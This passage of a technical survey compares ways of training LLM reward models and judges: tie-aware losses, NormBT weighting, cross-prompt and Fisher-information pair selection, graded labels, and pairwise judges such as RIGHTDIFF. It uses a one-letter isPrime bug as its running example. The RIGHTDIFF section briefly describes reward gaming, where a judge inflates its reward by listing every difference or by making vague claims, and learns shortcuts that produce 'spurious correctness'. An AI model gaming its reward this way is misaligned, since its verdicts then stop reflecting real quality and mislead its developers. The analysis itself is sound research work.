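| Ordinary | 62.2%, 50.8% | 58.2%, 52.0% |
| Adaptive margin | 67.4%, 62.6% | 64.8%, 58.2% |
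| Adaptive margin and text loss | 73.8%, 63.4% | 73.6%, 59.2% |

These are the largest gains of any change discussed here, though the baseline was barely better than guessing on new characters. A good part of the improvement on familiar characters came from the text loss. The candidate responses in this dataset came from six language models, so few pairs are likely to be near-identical.

### A separate outcome for ties

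If annotators may declare a tie, the loss needs a probability for it. The usual choice is a model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. It has a threshold t, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as the score difference below which a judge can't distinguish two competitors. If the annotator's random error follows a logistic distribution, the probabilities are

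P(chosen wins) = σ(d − t)

P(tie) = σ(d + t) − σ(d − t)

When t is zero, ties have probability zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the probability of a win is the Bradley–Terry probability shifted by a constant. For pairs with a clear winner, the loss is therefore the Bradley–Terry loss with a fixed margin of t.

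The new part is the loss for a tie, whose slope is σ(d − t) − σ(−d − t). This slope is zero at d = 0 and has the same sign as d everywhere else, so training pulls the two scores together whichever is higher. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses this loss for a reward model that grades generated videos. It sets t = ln 5, or about 1.6, which gives a tie a probability of two thirds when the scores are equal. If the reward model scores two equally good responses 4 apart, the tie label always narrows the gap, with a slope of 0.91, whereas a forced choice would narrow it only half the time. *Reward Lightning* reports that models trained with the ordinary loss often gave tied pairs sizeable gaps, while the new loss kept those gaps near zero.

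Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens when annotators perceive ties but have to choose anyway. If they choose at random, fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data gives

learned gap = d + ln [ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

where d is the true gap and θ = e^t. The second term has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. With θ = 5, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.58 and a true gap of 4 becomes 3.08. The shortfall never exceeds 0.96, but it takes away a larger share of the small gaps.

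The learned gap still rises with the true one, so the responses stay in the correct order and picking the best of several answers works as before. Reinforcement learning could be slower, since smaller gaps mean less reward variance. Liu and colleagues propose correcting existing datasets by treating the shortfall as a margin that changes with the gap. That margin is zero when the gap is zero, so it does not help with a close pair that the model scores as a tie. In their experiments on explicit ties, policies trained with the tie-aware loss did better than those trained with the ordinary one, but language models had labeled the ties. Liu and colleagues could not test ties labeled by people because few datasets record them.

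Roger Davidson's rival model from 1970 keeps the ratio between the two responses' chances of winning equal to the ratio of their strengths. The pairs with a clear winner then follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so a developer could discard the ties without biasing the estimated gaps in strength. Under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding the ties would exaggerate those gaps.

### Contrastive terms

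A contrastive term acts on the backbone's vectors, moving some apart or others closer together. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2024 study that sorted preference pairs by strength also introduced contrastive learning to help reward models tell chosen and rejected responses apart. A simple version penalises any pair whose vectors are closer than a set distance c:

L = L_BT + λ max(0, c − ‖v‖)²

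The error weight stays the same, but the extra term pushes the two vectors apart with strength 2λ(c − ‖v‖), which is greatest for the closest pairs. Moving them further apart would raise the upper bound on the reward gap and make later updates larger.

However, this push reaches the backbone's parameters through the same difference of Jacobians as the Bradley–Terry gradient, so for two nearly identical texts it mostly cancels too. The term also ignores the labels, so it separates the correct prime-factor program from a copy with a renamed variable just as readily as from the faulty program. A larger distance between the renamed copies makes it easier for the score head to learn a preference about variable names. An improvement in overall accuracy would not show which of these effects had occurred, so a test would have to measure the two kinds of pair separately.

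### NormBT

NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the representation distance rises:

L = −ω log σ(d), with ω = μ / (‖v‖ + ε)

Here μ is a running average of the representation distance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each training step, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the mean distance in the current batch. Training treats the weight ω as a constant because otherwise the model could lower its loss by moving vectors apart, which would shrink ω.

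The ideal weight would be the inverse of ‖∇_θ d‖, the full sensitivity of the gap to the parameters. Calculating this norm takes extra backward passes, so Xie and colleagues use the distance instead, which is available once the model has scored the two responses. This substitute is exact at the score head and approximate for the backbone.

For the two tied pairs from the earlier example, suppose μ is 2.75, the mean of their distances, and the learning rate is again 0.1 with a frozen backbone.

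| | Distance 0.5 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| NormBT weight | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| Gradient norm, ordinary loss | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient norm, NormBT | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Change in the gap, ordinary loss | 0.0125 | 1.25 |
| Change in the gap, NormBT | 0.069 | 0.69 |

NormBT equalises the gradient norms but not the growth of the reward gaps. That growth scales with the squared distance, and NormBT divides by the distance only once, so the far pair's advantage falls from hundredfold to tenfold. Removing the distance effect completely would require dividing by the squared distance, which would give the closest pairs enormous weights.

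NormBT also reduces interference between the pairs. Under the ordinary loss, a cosine of −0.1 between their difference vectors was enough for the far pair to cancel the close pair's progress. With NormBT, a single far pair can do this only if its vector points in exactly the opposite direction. Many far pairs with a common bias could still outweigh one close pair.

Xie and colleagues say that the weights stay near 1 on average, but this holds only if distances vary little. The two weights in the table average 3. In this example, NormBT instead preserves the average gradient norm at the score head, which is 1.375 with either loss.

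### Results on RewardBench and in Best-of-N selection

Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two backbones and two training sets of 80,000 pairs. The last column gives the change in the average over RewardBench's four categories.

| Training data | Backbone | Reasoning, ordinary | Reasoning, NormBT | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | gemma-2b-it | 75.4% | 80.7% | +1.3 |
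| Unified-Feedback | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71.7% | 76.9% | +1.7 |
| Skywork | gemma-2b-it | 77.5% | 80.7% | +1.5 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 67.1% | 74.6% | +1.2 |

(The second average gain is probably 2.3. The printed baseline average is 75.24, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

Reasoning accounts for all of the average gain in the first row. In the last row, the Reasoning score rose 7.6 points while Chat fell 2.2 and Safety 1.1, which suggests that reducing the weight of far-apart pairs can hurt performance in other categories. The Reasoning gains are larger than those from the margin, scaled and smoothed losses on Unified-Feedback, even though Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rates of all these baselines.

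To check that the gains were not due to chance, models were trained with each loss on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, using five random seeds. NormBT raised Reasoning accuracy from 65.3% to 70.5%, a gain of 5.16 ± 2.13 points, and raised the average by 1.46 ± 0.61 points. If the ± values are standard errors, each gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is decent evidence for a real effect but leaves its size unclear. With the ordinary loss, Reasoning accuracy was about 10 points higher in the main experiment, which used twice as many pairs, so more data helped more than the new loss did.

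The running average is essential. Without it, the overall score of gemma-2b-it dropped to 67.8%, well below the baseline's 72.2%, and Reasoning fell to 65.0%. The mean distance shifts considerably as the backbone trains, so weights without a moving reference would make every update larger or smaller together, which has the same effect as an unplanned change in the learning rate. How quickly the average adapts matters less. Keeping 70% of the old value at each step instead of 90% lowered the overall score by about a point.

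The similarity measure also mattered. Weights based on the average of all token vectors gave 69.7% overall, and weights based on cosine similarity gave 71.9%, both below the baseline. This fits the gradient calculation for the score head.

Xie and colleagues also added the sum-to-zero penalty to the ordinary loss. The average stayed at 72.2%, and Reasoning fell by a point to 74.4%.

In a test closer to practical use, each reward model scored up to 402 candidate answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model then scored its highest-scoring answer. Reward models trained with NormBT selected answers with higher gold scores than those trained with any other loss tested. Adding NormBT's weight to the margin, scaled and smoothed losses also improved their results, and the smoothed loss improved most.

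The gold model in this test, however, is itself a reward model, with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full Unified-Feedback collection. It may miss the same small errors as the models it grades. If so, the test would not penalize a reward model for choosing a program like the faulty `isPrime` one. The test also did not include training a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Whether the gains come from subtle errors

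If the theory is right, NormBT should help most on pairs with small representation distances. Xie and colleagues sorted the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two losses ranked correctly by distance. NormBT's largest advantage was among the closest pairs, which include the `isPrime` programs. This is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. However, the plot shows counts of pairs, so distances with more pairs can show a larger advantage even if the rate of improvement is the same.

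Results on other benchmarks are weaker.

| Test | Ordinary | NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| RM-Bench, Math | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| RM-Bench, Code | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| PPE, correctness questions | 50.8% | 51.3% |

Both models still rank more than two thirds of the Hard comparisons incorrectly. The 3-point gain on Hard, with a small loss on Easy, suggests a slightly weaker preference for elaborate style. The 1-point gain on Normal is small, but more encouraging than any result from the sum-to-zero penalty on that benchmark.

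The code results are the most troubling, because the method's motivating example is a one-letter bug. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Code category stayed at chance, and on PPE's programming questions it was 56.1% with either loss. RewardBench's Reasoning score gives equal weight to mathematics and code, and the paper doesn't report them separately. Since RM-Bench Math did improve, much of the gain in the Reasoning score may come from mathematics. But few code pairs in RM-Bench are likely to be as similar as the `isPrime` programs, so NormBT could help with tiny edits without helping the model recognise broken code in general.

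The backbones have only two to three billion parameters and may not represent the relevant errors, in which case a larger weight can't help. Xie and colleagues did not test larger models. A more capable backbone might benefit more, because it has more knowledge for the score head to use, or less, because it already places right and wrong answers further apart.

### The `isPrime` pair and a true tie

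NormBT relies on close pairs being labeled correctly, whereas margins and scaled losses rely on the stated strength of a preference. These assumptions fail on different pairs. The table compares the gradient norm at the score head for four pairs, all with a reward gap of zero. The close pairs are 0.5 apart and the others 5 apart. In the two clear cases, annotators call the winner "much better" (m = 3). In the two true ties, they pick a winner at random and call it "slightly better" (m = 1), except in the last row, where they may declare a tie.

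| Loss | `isPrime` programs (close, clear) | Renamed variable (close, tied) | Refusal and compliance (far, clear) | Two equally good essays (far, tied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin | 0.48 | 0.37 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Scaled | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| NormBT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| NormBT, scaled | 4.1 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
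| Tie-aware, t = ln 5 | 0.42 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |

The margin and scaled losses rightly give the `isPrime` pair more weight than the renamed-variable pair, but the `isPrime` pair still has only a tenth of the refusal pair's influence. Both losses also depend on the annotator noticing how serious the bug is. If the annotator overlooks it and calls the correct program "slightly better", the scaled loss treats the pair exactly like the renamed-variable pair.

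NormBT makes the update from the `isPrime` pair as large as the one from the refusal pair, but it does the same for the renamed-variable pair, whose label is random. The update from that label is now 5.5 times as large as before. Over many such pairs the updates still average out to zero, but their variance grows by a factor of about 30. If a careless annotator prefers the faulty `isPrime` program, the update toward that mistake is also 5.5 times as large. For the equally good essays, NormBT nearly halves the update from the random label. Whether it adds noise overall therefore depends on which kind of tie is more common in the data.

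Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that datasets with many near-duplicates or noisy labels may need careful handling. Their experiments largely avoided the problem because they used two training sets that were curated or labelled by people, and removed pairs with identical ratings. They did not add noise to see how quickly the benefit disappears.

NormBT can also give a pair too much weight when the distance is a poor guide to the backbone's sensitivity, and for the Llama model it was only a moderately good guide at the beginning of training. If two substantially different texts happen to have vectors 0.05 apart, their weight is 55, and it multiplies a backbone gradient that may not have been small. Only ε limits how large the weight can get.

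Combining NormBT with the scaled loss scored 80.8% on Reasoning and 73.4% overall with gemma-2b-it, about the same as NormBT alone (80.7% and 73.6%). The combination seems best in theory because it separates the `isPrime` pair from the renamed variable and removes the advantage of distance. However, the preference strengths in that test came from differences between ratings, which may have been too noisy to help. A tie-aware loss would give the renamed variable no push, even after multiplication by NormBT's weight, but only if the dataset records ties. Xie and colleagues and HelpSteer2-Preference both removed tied pairs before training.

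## Changing the data or the form of the judge

Giving a close pair more weight helps only if the label is right and the backbone can represent the difference between the responses. Developers can also change which responses annotators compare, ask them for more information than which response is better, or use a judge that reads both responses together.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

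The Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of two responses, which don't have to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose cross-prompt comparison, in which annotators choose between two responses drawn at random from the whole dataset, each shown with its own prompt. They expect these pairs to differ more in quality on average than pairs that share a prompt, which would make the labels more reliable.

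Their theorem gives conditions under which cross-prompt pairs have, on average, at least as many correct labels as same-prompt pairs. The quality of the answers to each prompt must follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and its shape must be the same for every prompt, though its centre and width can vary. The chance of a correct label must depend only on the gap in quality between the two answers, and must rise with that gap at a slowing rate.

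The quality gap between two answers is typically wider when they answer different prompts, because it then includes the difference between the prompts' average qualities. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1 among the answers to one prompt, and the prompts' averages are also normally distributed with a variance of 1. Under the annotator model with skill β = 1, 72.5% of labels are then correct for same-prompt pairs and 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs.

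In this example, however, half the variance of the cross-prompt gaps comes from the prompts. Part of each label therefore reflects which prompt tends to get better answers, which doesn't help to rank answers to the same prompt. The theorem also assumes that people can compare a prime-factor program with a letter of condolence on one scale of quality as reliably as they compare two programs. The experiments don't test this assumption, because a gold reward model supplied the quality scores and the annotators were simulated.

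Sun and colleagues ran the experiments with six language models and two Anthropic datasets. Each reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the gold model measured the improvement.

| Same-prompt pairs | Result with these pairs | Effect of switching to cross-prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | Better answers selected | Further improvement |
| The two middle-ranked of ten answers | Often no useful reward model | Large improvement |
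| The highest- and lowest-ranked of ten | Better answers selected | Little change |

The benefit of switching correlated strongly with how close the same-prompt answers were in gold score. The method therefore addresses near-ties in that score. The study did not measure similarity in wording or representation.

Cross-prompt comparison may make near-identical pairs harder to label. An annotator who sees the two `isPrime` programs side by side can find the altered letter by comparing them. If each program appears next to an unrelated essay, the annotator has to notice the bug without a correct version to compare it with.

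### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Random pairing doesn't account for what the dataset already covers. *Reviving The Classics* adapts a method from the design of experiments that chooses pairs so that the sum of their Fisher information matrices has a large determinant. The determinant is large only if the data carry information about every direction in the representation.

Let M be the information matrix so far, v the new pair's difference vector and p the predicted probability that the first response wins. Adding the pair multiplies the determinant by

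1 + p(1 − p) vᵀM⁻¹v

Suppose a dataset already has 1,000 tied pairs at distance 5 that differ only in length. M starts with a value of 1 in every direction, because otherwise the determinant would be zero until the pairs covered every direction. The information value in the length direction is then 6,251. Another such pair raises the determinant by 0.1%, but a tied pair at distance 0.5 that differs only in correctness raises it by 6.25%. The close pair is about 60 times as useful by this measure, although its total information is a hundred times smaller.

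The rule therefore favours a close pair if its two vectors differ in a direction that other pairs don't cover. The rule still depends on the backbone, since a pair whose two vectors are identical has a value of zero. Selection doesn't change the gradient, so a model trained with the ordinary loss would learn slowly from the close pair even after annotators had labelled it.

### Removing close pairs or building them

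Some developers treat close pairs as noise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 could call a response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta merged the first two levels for training and discarded the rest. HelpSteer2-Preference also dropped pairs without a clear winner. Skywork-Reward-V2 started with 40 million pairs and trained on a curated subset of 26 million. People verified some annotations, and language models curated the data at scale under human guidance.

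Other methods create close pairs on purpose. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, in which a language model identifies the attributes that make an answer good and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. These pairs aren't always near-identical, since making an answer less clear or less complete may change many words. Crome also adds pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. The paper reports accuracy gains on RewardBench of up to 5.4% on average and up to 13.2% in a single category.

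One of the datasets behind RIGHTDIFF uses a bug-injection method closer to the `isPrime` case. According to Chen and colleagues, its creators introduced bugs into working programs and paired each buggy version with its original. They also removed comments that mentioned the bug, because a judge could otherwise identify the buggy program without understanding the code.

Building many close pairs can compensate for the weak signal from each. In the earlier worked example, the close pair's reward gap grew a hundredth as much in one step as the far pair's. If a hundred close pairs have the same difference vector and their updates add up, each pair's gap grows as much as the far pair's did. This works only if the backbone represents the bugs similarly. If the bugs are unrelated and their difference vectors are at right angles, an update on one pair doesn't widen the gap for the others.

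The two methods in this dispute mostly apply to different pairs. Meta's filter removes near-ties, while bug injection creates near-identical pairs with a large difference in quality. The methods conflict only when a filter misclassifies one kind of pair as the other.

| Selection rule | `isPrime` programs | Renamed variable | Two equally good essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop slight preferences | Kept if the annotator sees how serious the bug is | Dropped | Dropped |
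| Drop pairs on which a model disagrees with the label | Dropped if the model prefers the faulty program | About half dropped | About half dropped |
| Keep pairs that a model judges correctly 2 to 6 times out of 8 | Usually kept if the model has to guess, dropped if it nearly always picks the same program | Usually kept | Usually kept |
| Insert one tested error | Created | Created only as a control, with a tie label | Not created |

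Chen and colleagues used the second and third rules in sequence. A large language model first judged about 109,000 pairs, counting only those on which it agreed with the original label. They used 50,000 of these for the first stage of training. For reinforcement learning, they selected 5,000 of the remaining pairs that the partly trained judge got right two to six times in eight attempts.

This second filter removes pairs that the judge nearly always gets wrong, which may be mislabelled or too difficult. But it removes few ties, because a judge that guesses at random is right two to six times out of eight 93% of the time. If the judge always misses the bug in the `isPrime` pair and has to guess, the filter usually keeps that pair too, so it doesn't separate the pair from a true tie. It drops the pair if the judge picks the same program almost every time, whether right or wrong.

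A model's repeated errors on a pair are weak evidence that the label is wrong, at least in carefully checked data. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, selected 50 RewardBench comparisons that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in natural language processing judged each pair, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time. Raw preference data has far more errors. Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted pairs by preference strength and found that many of the labels on which reward models disagreed were probably wrong.

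For code, running both programs distinguishes hard pairs from mislabeled ones better than either kind of filter. For text without such a test, a second human review with the differences highlighted would distinguish them, but it would cost more. None of these studies compares filtering pairs with constructing them while holding the number of pairs and the backbone fixed.

### Labels with more than two values

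A developer can train on slight preferences instead of discarding them. Liu and colleagues represent each judgement by a number Z between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the first response is better, 0 that the second is better, and 0.5 that they are equal. They use Z as the probability in the soft-label loss, so training on a tie moves unequal scores closer together.

They assume that the expected value of Z equals the share of the population who would prefer the first response. To make this more plausible, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would agree. The reward gap for a pair with that label then settles at ln 3, or about 1.1.

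Under this assumption, labels with more levels give the same expected loss with less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option, the label might be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 (a tie) with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06.

The reduction is much larger for near-ties. At a true gap of 0.1, about 52.5% of people prefer the better response. A binary label has a variance of 0.249, while the three-level label, which is "equal" 95% of the time, has a variance of 0.012, about 21 times smaller. The noise in the gradient at a given gap falls by the same factor.

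Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels can't increase the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well the possible models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the gap between training loss and loss on new data.

A test of the theory took the probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, sampled labels from them, and then trained two smaller models. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on RewardBench.

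| Label | Llama 1B: same source | Llama 1B: RewardBench | Gemma 2B: same source | Gemma 2B: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option accounts for most of the gain on RewardBench, while accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changes. However, the large reward model that produced the probabilities ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Finer labels carry more information from that model, so finer labels from people might help less. People may also use the levels inconsistently, which the simulation excludes by design.

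A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Without ties, the Gemma model ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly but had a loss of 6.48 against the large model's probabilities. A model that scored every pair as a tie would have a loss of 0.69. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties reduced the Gemma model's loss to 0.60 and the Llama model's from 1.04 to 0.33.

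Ties therefore corrected severe overconfidence but did little to improve ranking on new data. With 25% ties, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and stayed at about 77% for Llama, and higher shares of ties brought no steady improvement. With only ties, both models scored at or below chance, as expected when no label indicates which response is better.

Liu and colleagues argue that this loss is a better choice than the Rao–Kupper model of ties, because it needs no threshold and a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people declare a tie. But it relies on annotators noticing the difference between responses. If they overlook the bug and call the two `isPrime` programs equal, the loss trains the reward model to score them equally.

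### Ratings and win-or-lose labels

Annotators can also grade each response separately. A regression reward model learns to predict the grades, usually for several attributes such as correctness and verbosity, by minimising the squared error. For one attribute with grade y, the loss is

L = (w · h − y)²

Its gradient at the score head is 2(w · h − y)h, which contains the whole representation h of a single response. It may therefore seem that regression avoids the weak signal from close pairs. But suppose the correct `isPrime` program has a grade of 4, the faulty one has a grade of 0, and the model gives both a score of 2. The combined gradient is

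−4h_chosen + 4h_rejected = −4v

where v is the difference vector. The common part cancels, and the distance between the representations limits the update just as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. If the model gave both programs a score of 0, it would first raise both scores and only then have to learn the difference.

Regression also gives the reward gap a finite target, because the grades measure how large the difference is, and it gives two equally good responses equal targets instead of a random winner. But an annotator who grades programs one at a time is less likely to notice a single wrong letter.

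Ahrabian and colleagues compared the two methods across 40 language models on HelpSteer2, which has both grades and preferences for the same responses. They trained each model once to predict grades and once with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for six of the models, with the result from training on grades first.

| Backbone | Average | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
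| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1%, 72.3% | 95.8%, 83.8% | 94.3%, 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5%, 76.1% | 94.7%, 90.5% | 90.7%, 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2%, 68.7% | 95.3%, 78.2% | 84.7%, 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.0%, 69.9% | 94.7%, 84.1% | 80.7%, 81.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7%, 56.9% | 95.3%, 70.4% | 59.3%, 58.9% |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4%, 74.1% | 89.7%, 83.5% | 57.0%, 75.8% |

Regression was better for five of the six, often by more than 10 points. But the Bradley–Terry models also did badly on Chat, where most pairs are easy, which suggests that they had trained too little. Ahrabian and colleagues trained them for one pass in batches of 64, or about 106 updates with the 6,766 pairs that HelpSteer2-Preference used. The regression models made two passes over individually graded responses. The same pairs contain 13,532 responses, which would give about 423 updates, and the regression data also included the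 pairs that annotators couldn't distinguish.

The regression models also used preference labels indirectly, because Ahrabian and colleagues combined the predicted grades into one score by searching for the weights that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. They note that earlier work found the two methods performed about equally well with models of around 70 billion parameters. The comparison is good evidence that grades work well on a small dataset, but it doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry loss would do worse with equal training.

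The choice of backbone had effects of similar size. With grades, a plain Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.9%, and a version fine-tuned on good answers averaged 84.2%. After direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, that version averaged only 80.2%, and its Reasoning accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.5%. A developer may get a better reward model by starting from an earlier checkpoint.

Sun and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, a classifier trained to predict whether a single response was chosen or rejected. Its output before the sigmoid serves as the score. The classifiers lost less performance than Bradley–Terry models as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. For a near-identical pair with both scores at zero, the classifier's gradient at the score head is half the difference vector, the same as in the Bradley–Terry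 loss, so the classifier doesn't give the pair a stronger signal.

### Reading both responses together

A scalar reward model must carry information about a wrong letter to the program's last token, with nothing along the way to indicate that the letter matters. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses as one text, then picks a winner.

In such a text, the network's attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, can connect the second program to the first. Suppose the correct program comes first and contains `isPrime(j`, while the second has `isPrime(n` in the same place. Language models are good at continuing repeated text, so `n` is a surprising token there, although it would look plausible in a program on its own. Later layers can use this mismatch, and the judge's final vector can represent the difference directly.

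This also changes the gradient. If a linear layer turns the final joint vector u into the log-odds of the verdict, the gradient at that layer has length (1 − p)‖u‖, where p is the probability of the correct verdict. u does not shrink as the two responses become more alike.

The advantage is smaller than this formula suggests, because the judge must also reverse its verdict when the responses swap places. The two versions of the text differ in only two letters but have opposite correct verdicts. If their joint vectors are almost the same, the two updates mostly cancel. Joint reading therefore helps only to the extent that the backbone represents both the mismatch and which program contains the error.

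A judge that fails to do this may fall back on position, for example by favouring whichever response comes first. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the accuracy, but an average can hide inconsistency. A judge with 76% accuracy might be right in both orders on 60% of pairs, right in only one order on 32%, and wrong in both on 8%. For near-identical pairs, the share on which the verdict changes with the order would be worth reporting separately.

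Comparing responses in pairs also takes more computation. A scalar model needs one pass per response and generates no text. Xie and colleagues' selection test had up to 402 candidate answers per prompt. A scalar model would compute 402 scores for that many answers, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 161,202 verdicts. A knockout tournament reduces this to 401 comparisons, or 802 verdicts in both orders, but one early mistake can eliminate the best answer.

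Pairwise verdicts also don't provide a single score for reinforcement learning. The judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores is consistent with its verdicts. A developer can use the share of comparisons an answer wins as its score, but with eight answers and one verdict per pair, that share can take only eight values. It also depends on which other answers the policy wrote.

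### RIGHTDIFF

RIGHTDIFF, the judge that lists differences before it picks a winner, writes four parts in one run:

1. It lists up to six differences, quotes the evidence from each response and marks every difference as material or immaterial.
2. It turns the material differences into general criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion.
4. It weighs these results and picks a winner.

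For the `isPrime` pair, a successful judge would quote the two function calls and mark the difference as material, because it makes the result wrong. For the renamed variable, it should mark the difference as immaterial. But the instructions don't allow ties, so the judge must still pick a winner between two equally good programs.

Chen and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate examples written by a much larger model. When that model wrote the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the responses, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to favour one response. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if the judge picked the wrong winner. If it picked the right one, the reward was the share of a reference list of reasons that it found, so finding two of three reasons earned about 0.67.

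The scoring counts no more claims than there are reference reasons, and each claim can match only one reason. Otherwise, the judge could raise its reward by listing every possible difference or by making vague claims that match several reasons. When Chen and colleagues removed the limit on claims, the average number of listed differences rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

The table compares training methods for the eight-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the percentage for "spurious correctness", meaning correct verdicts that lack the reference reasons.

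| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Reward for the winner only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Sum of the two rewards | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| Product of the two rewards | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the winner improved accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong response. This suggests that a pairwise judge can learn shortcuts, much as a scalar model does. However, a language model wrote the reference reasons, so spurious correctness measures disagreement with that model's explanations. These ablations also change only the reinforcement-learning reward, so they don't isolate what the list of differences contributes.

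RIGHTDIFF has the highest average over the two benchmarks of any model in the paper (81.1%, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o), but its RewardBench score of 86.1% is below those of GPT-4o (86.7%) and three scalar models, including ArmoRM (90.4%). On the Reasoning category, RIGHTDIFF scored 86.2%, about 11 points below ArmoRM. ArmoRM's much lower score on RM-Bench's code questions makes it doubtful that it understands programs better, but RIGHTDIFF has not been shown to be better on one-letter bugs either.

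Chen and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs for direct preference optimisation of a seven-billion-parameter policy. Training raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.2% to 42.5%, compared with 41.5% when an older Skywork reward model supplied the labels. The gain over the scalar model is small, given that the judge may write up to 2,048 tokens per verdict.

### Reasoning before a separate score

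A judge can also reason about one response at a time and then give it a score. This keeps the single score that reinforcement learning needs, but the judge can't compare the two responses directly. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) trains such a judge with the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The judge first writes some reasoning about the response. A further prompt then asks whether the response is good, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes". Because the reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, the response's strength p is the average of this probability over all possible reasoning. The probability of the recorded label is

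p_chosen / (p_chosen + p_rejected)

which is the original Bradley–Terry formula, with the chance of a "Yes" as the strength. The gradient of the loss is

−[p_rejected / (p_chosen + p_rejected)] · (∇ ln p_chosen − ∇ ln p_rejected)

The factor in square brackets is the familiar error weight. Feng and colleagues estimate the averages from several samples of reasoning per response. They point out that the usual reinforcement-learning methods for judges lack this factor, so they keep giving full weight to pairs the judge already handles well.

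Suppose the judge always gives the correct `isPrime` program a "Yes" probability of 0.9. For the faulty program, it gives 0.1 when its reasoning finds the bug and 0.9 when it doesn't. If it finds the bug half the time, the faulty program has a strength of 0.5, and the recorded label has a probability of 0.9/1.4, or 64%. If it finds the bug 90% of the time, the faulty program's strength falls to 0.18 and the label's probability rises to 83%.

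Training can produce this improvement by changing the reasoning. With one sample of each kind for the faulty program, the estimated gradient pushes down the reasoning that missed the bug nine times as strongly as the reasoning that found it, because the weights are proportional to 0.9 and 0.1. The two samples are different texts, so their updates need not cancel as they do when the network reads two almost identical programs. Once the judge has written that the function always returns 1, its final answer no longer depends on the small difference that one letter makes to a vector. The method can reinforce such reasoning only if the judge produces it at least occasionally.

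Feng and colleagues tested the judge on helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following, and mathematics, using about 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs for each. They report that it consistently outperformed generative judges trained with earlier methods. They also found that those methods were often unstable and frequently did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so written reasoning alone does not guarantee a better judge.

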